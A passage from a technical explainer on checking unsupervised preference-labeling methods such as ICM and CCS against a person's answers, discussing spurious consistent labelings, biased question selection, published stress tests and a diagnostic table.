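If the person's own answers are wrong 10% of the time at random, even a perfect labeling would match only 18 of 20 on average. Expected agreement is q + p(1 − 2q), where p is the labeling's true accuracy and q is the person's error rate. Correcting for a 10% error rate changes the interval to 73–100%.

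Twenty check questions would use up the whole budget in many sessions. Asking 20 people five check questions each and combining the results gives an estimate of how well the method works on average. That average is weak evidence of how well it works for any one person, especially someone with unusual tastes.

### Why selected questions can't serve as a check

If the search treats answers as hard constraints, the final labeling will match all of them even if it is wrong. Comparing each answer with the labeling the search had before using that answer avoids this problem, but the search still tends to select hard questions, which biases the comparison. *Active Testing* (2021) describes this bias for model testing in general.

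Suppose a labeling is right on 95% of 1,600 easy cases and 60% of 400 hard ones, or 88% overall. Twenty questions about hard cases would show about 12 agreements, suggesting only 60% accuracy. Asking about low-confidence cases can also overestimate accuracy if the model is confidently wrong about someone's tastes. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues found that the stopping rule based on newly requested labels, which in their experiment were for low-confidence cases, behaved inconsistently across data sets.

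*Generative Active Testing* (2026) likewise requires that a selected test set give an unbiased estimate for the full set. One way to do this is to draw cases at random within groups and weight each group's result by its share of the full set. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard. If ten out of ten easy cases and six out of ten hard ones agree, the estimate is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92%, whereas the raw count gives 80%. This works only if every case has some chance of selection. A rule that always picks the least certain case gives most cases no chance, so no weighting can correct its estimate.

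### Why consistency doesn't identify the right concept

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved how little a simple consistency score can show. They studied contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a model's knowledge in its internal activations. CCS adds "yes" and then "no" to each question and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. It minimises

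[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. If h is any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the text contains the word "banana", then setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. An irrelevant feature can therefore score as well as the truth. The proof shows only that such solutions exist. Which one the training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the algorithm.

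CCS often found a consistent but wrong labeling in experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then often sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to chance. When the prompt included a character called Alice and her randomly assigned opinion of each review, the methods predicted her opinion.

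In a third test, Alice disliked capitalism, so she answered questions about a text's topic incorrectly when the topic was a company and correctly otherwise. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, matched her wrong answers about companies. Those probes still did well on other topics, so a check that left out companies would have missed the problem.

Wen and colleagues say that mutual predictability addresses the problem that Farquhar and colleagues found. Mutual predictability penalises arbitrary labels, but choosing "the longer reply", "the kinder reply" or "the reply Alice likes" can each produce predictable labels. A high score shows that the labels follow a pattern the model can predict, which may not be the pattern of the person's preferences.

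Changes in the score aren't a reliable guide either. When Mahbub and colleagues added human answers, coherence fell but accuracy rose. Long Gibbs runs made the answers more alike but hardly better. In the original sauce example, Qiu and colleagues note that once the sampler reaches mayonnaise on both, it can't leave. The labels would therefore stay the same even if the person hated mayonnaise.

### The sun-poem test

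Wen and colleagues designed the "sun" poem task to be impossible without human labels, and ICM did no better than guessing on it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and ran the test with Llama 70B.

ICM could satisfy asymmetry here and find labels that all fit an ordinary idea of good poetry. If that idea has nothing to do with the sun, about half of the labels will be wrong. Neither the score nor the logical rules would reveal this, but comparing the labels with the person's answers to 20 random questions almost certainly would. A labeling that is 50% accurate matches 15 or more of 20 answers only 2% of the time.

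More restarts wouldn't help. Putting some of the person's answers in the prompt might help, and so might asking why they preferred one poem to another. Wen and colleagues didn't test how many answers ICM would need to find the rule.

### Stress tests with more realistic problems

Canavan and colleagues tested three problems that can arise even in tasks not designed to be impossible. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some methods, including bootstrapping, prompted the model for labels. Others trained probes on its activations, as CCS does. An *easy-to-hard* method trained a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder task.

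**Salient but irrelevant features.** For each math problem, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed most results by less than five points, and a different verb tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it was the most salient to the model.

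A similar pattern appeared in real data. On comments from a news site, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Only bootstrapping did better, but it was among the methods whose labels for political statements matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness.

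Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct math solutions in the unlabeled training set. CCS and a similar method did much worse than usual when every solution was correct, but as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong.

They also tested whether methods could distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one; guessing would score 50%. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, the only score above 75% was the easy-to-hard method's 87% with the larger model. With the smaller model, that method scored 67%.

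Preference data can avoid this problem if every comparison appears in both directions, because exactly half the correct labels are then "yes". Judgments about single cases, such as "this reply is acceptable", have no such guarantee.

**Questions with no settled answer.** In the test that mixed math solutions with political value judgments, Canavan and colleagues measured the share of total variation in scores that came from the math solutions. The share would be 50% if the two sets of scores had the same distribution, and close to 100% if the political scores were all near the middle. Every method scored below 60%, including some that did well on the math. In one example, CCS mostly separated the math from the politics, which it was not meant to do.

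### How much did labeled easy cases help?

Canavan and colleagues also combined the labeled number comparisons with unsupervised methods. One version trained a probe to do well on those comparisons and to be consistent on the harder, unlabeled task. Another combined 128 or 256 probes, giving more weight to those that did well on the comparisons. A probe that ranked 90% of the comparisons correctly got about 55 times the weight of one with chance accuracy.

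These combinations sometimes did better than other methods but weren't reliable. For political statements, only ensembles based on principal component analysis (which finds the main directions in which activations vary) followed correctness more closely than political leaning. Canavan and colleagues also tested ensembles weighted without any labeled cases, so the labels may not explain this success. For computer commands, the combinations did worse on unbalanced data than the easy-to-hard method did alone with the larger model, so adding the unlabeled cases seems to have made the results worse there.

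An easy case can distinguish two concepts only if its label depends on which concept the person is using. If one reply is accurate, kind and concise, and the other is none of these, choosing the first doesn't show which quality the person values. It's more useful to ask about cases where the qualities conflict.

### How a wrong labeling can survive the person's answers

Suppose someone prefers the shorter reply in each of 2,000 comparisons, but the model leans toward thorough replies. Given the other labels, it assigns an average probability of 0.95 to each label in the "thorough" labeling and 0.90 to each label in the "short" one. The difference is only 0.078 bits per label, but over all 2,000 labels the wrong labeling scores 156 bits higher on coherence.

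Suppose the person answers 20 random questions, and the two labelings disagree on half of them. With hard constraints, the search can keep the "thorough" labeling and treat those ten answers as exceptions. If each exception has a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.95, the ten together lower that labeling's score by 42 bits. The wrong labeling still scores more than 110 bits higher than the correct one, so the search doesn't change any of the other labels.

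With fewer than about 545 cases, the "short" labeling would win. This calculation assumes that the exceptions don't affect the model's confidence in the other labels. In practice, they should reduce that confidence, which would help the right labeling. Still, the calculation shows why a small trial set can give the person's answers more influence.

A lead of 156 bits would mean that the person was about 10⁴⁷ times more likely to want thoroughness than brevity, and no one should be that sure about a stranger's taste. When two labelings are plausible, it's more reasonable to start with even odds and use the person's answers to choose between them.

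### Finding a question that separates the rivals

One answer can be enough to choose between two labelings. If they disagree on a case and the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the person's answer on that case changes the odds between the labelings by a factor of nine. Starting from even odds, one answer gives the labeling it supports a probability of 90%, and a second answer supporting the same labeling raises that to about 99%.

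Questions chosen within a single labeling can miss such cases. Suppose the search has found only the "thorough" labeling:

| Comparison | Probability of "yes" if the person values thoroughness | Probability of "yes" if they value brevity | Uncertainty within the "thorough" labeling | Information about which they value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long, thorough reply and a short one | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
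| Two replies of similar length and detail | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

A rule that picks the least certain label chooses the second comparison, whose answer gives almost no evidence about which concept is right. It never picks the first because that label already has high confidence. Mahbub and colleagues' rule has this weakness because it measures confidence within one labeling.

The computer can choose the first comparison only if it has found the rival labeling. Restarts may find it, as they did in the test where half of the probes copied Alice's mistakes. But when the prompt stated Alice's opinion of every review, the restarts consistently learned that opinion. Agreement between different methods isn't much better evidence. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and a method that ignores consistency agreed more often than their accuracies would explain.

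It's therefore worth creating rival labelings by running the search several times with prompts that favor different qualities, such as brevity, kindness or accuracy, then asking the person about cases on which the labelings confidently disagree. If the answers contain no errors, three well-chosen questions can separate eight rivals. If none of the rivals fits the answers, the person may have a rule like the one about the sun, and an open question about their reasons is more useful than another comparison.

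Random questions are still needed to catch rival labelings nobody thought of. If two labelings disagree on half the cases, five random questions have a 3% chance of missing every disagreement. If they disagree on 5% of cases, 20 random questions have a 36% chance of missing every disagreement. Drawing some questions from each topic reduces this risk when the disagreements are concentrated in one topic.

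### Judging a finished run

The wording of the prompt can also affect the labels. On TruthfulQA, adding a passage about a professor who answers carefully made the methods that Farquhar and colleagues tested more accurate on the same questions. Running the search with several reasonable wordings can show which labels depend on the wording. One can also add a randomly chosen, irrelevant opinion to each case and see whether the labels follow it.

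| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every label is "yes" | The degenerate solution, or a one-sided set of cases | Ask about a few random cases | List comparisons in both directions and enforce asymmetry |
| The score is high, but about half of the held-out answers disagree | The search found another concept | Ask about cases where rival labelings disagree | Add answers or the person's reasons to the prompt, then search again |
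| Nearly all held-out answers disagree | The labels are the mirror image of the right ones | Ask about two or three clear cases | Reverse every label and check new random cases |
| Restarts have similar scores but different labels | The score can't separate the rivals | Ask about a case on which they disagree | Keep the labeling that fits the answers |
| Restarts have very different scores | The search is unreliable | Repeat it with the same answers | Use more restarts or bootstrapping |
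| Answers change their own labels but few others | The model treats them as exceptions | Repeat the search with a few hundred cases | Use fewer cases, or compare rival labelings directly |
| Labels follow an irrelevant opinion or change with the prompt's wording | A feature of the prompt is more salient than the preference | Remove the feature or reword the prompt | Use neutral prompts and ask about labels that change |
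| Errors are concentrated in one topic | The preference depends on the setting | Ask random questions within that topic | Describe the setting and label the topic separately |
| The model is confident where the person has no preference | The case has no settled answer | Repeat the question later and allow "no preference" | Leave the case unlabeled |
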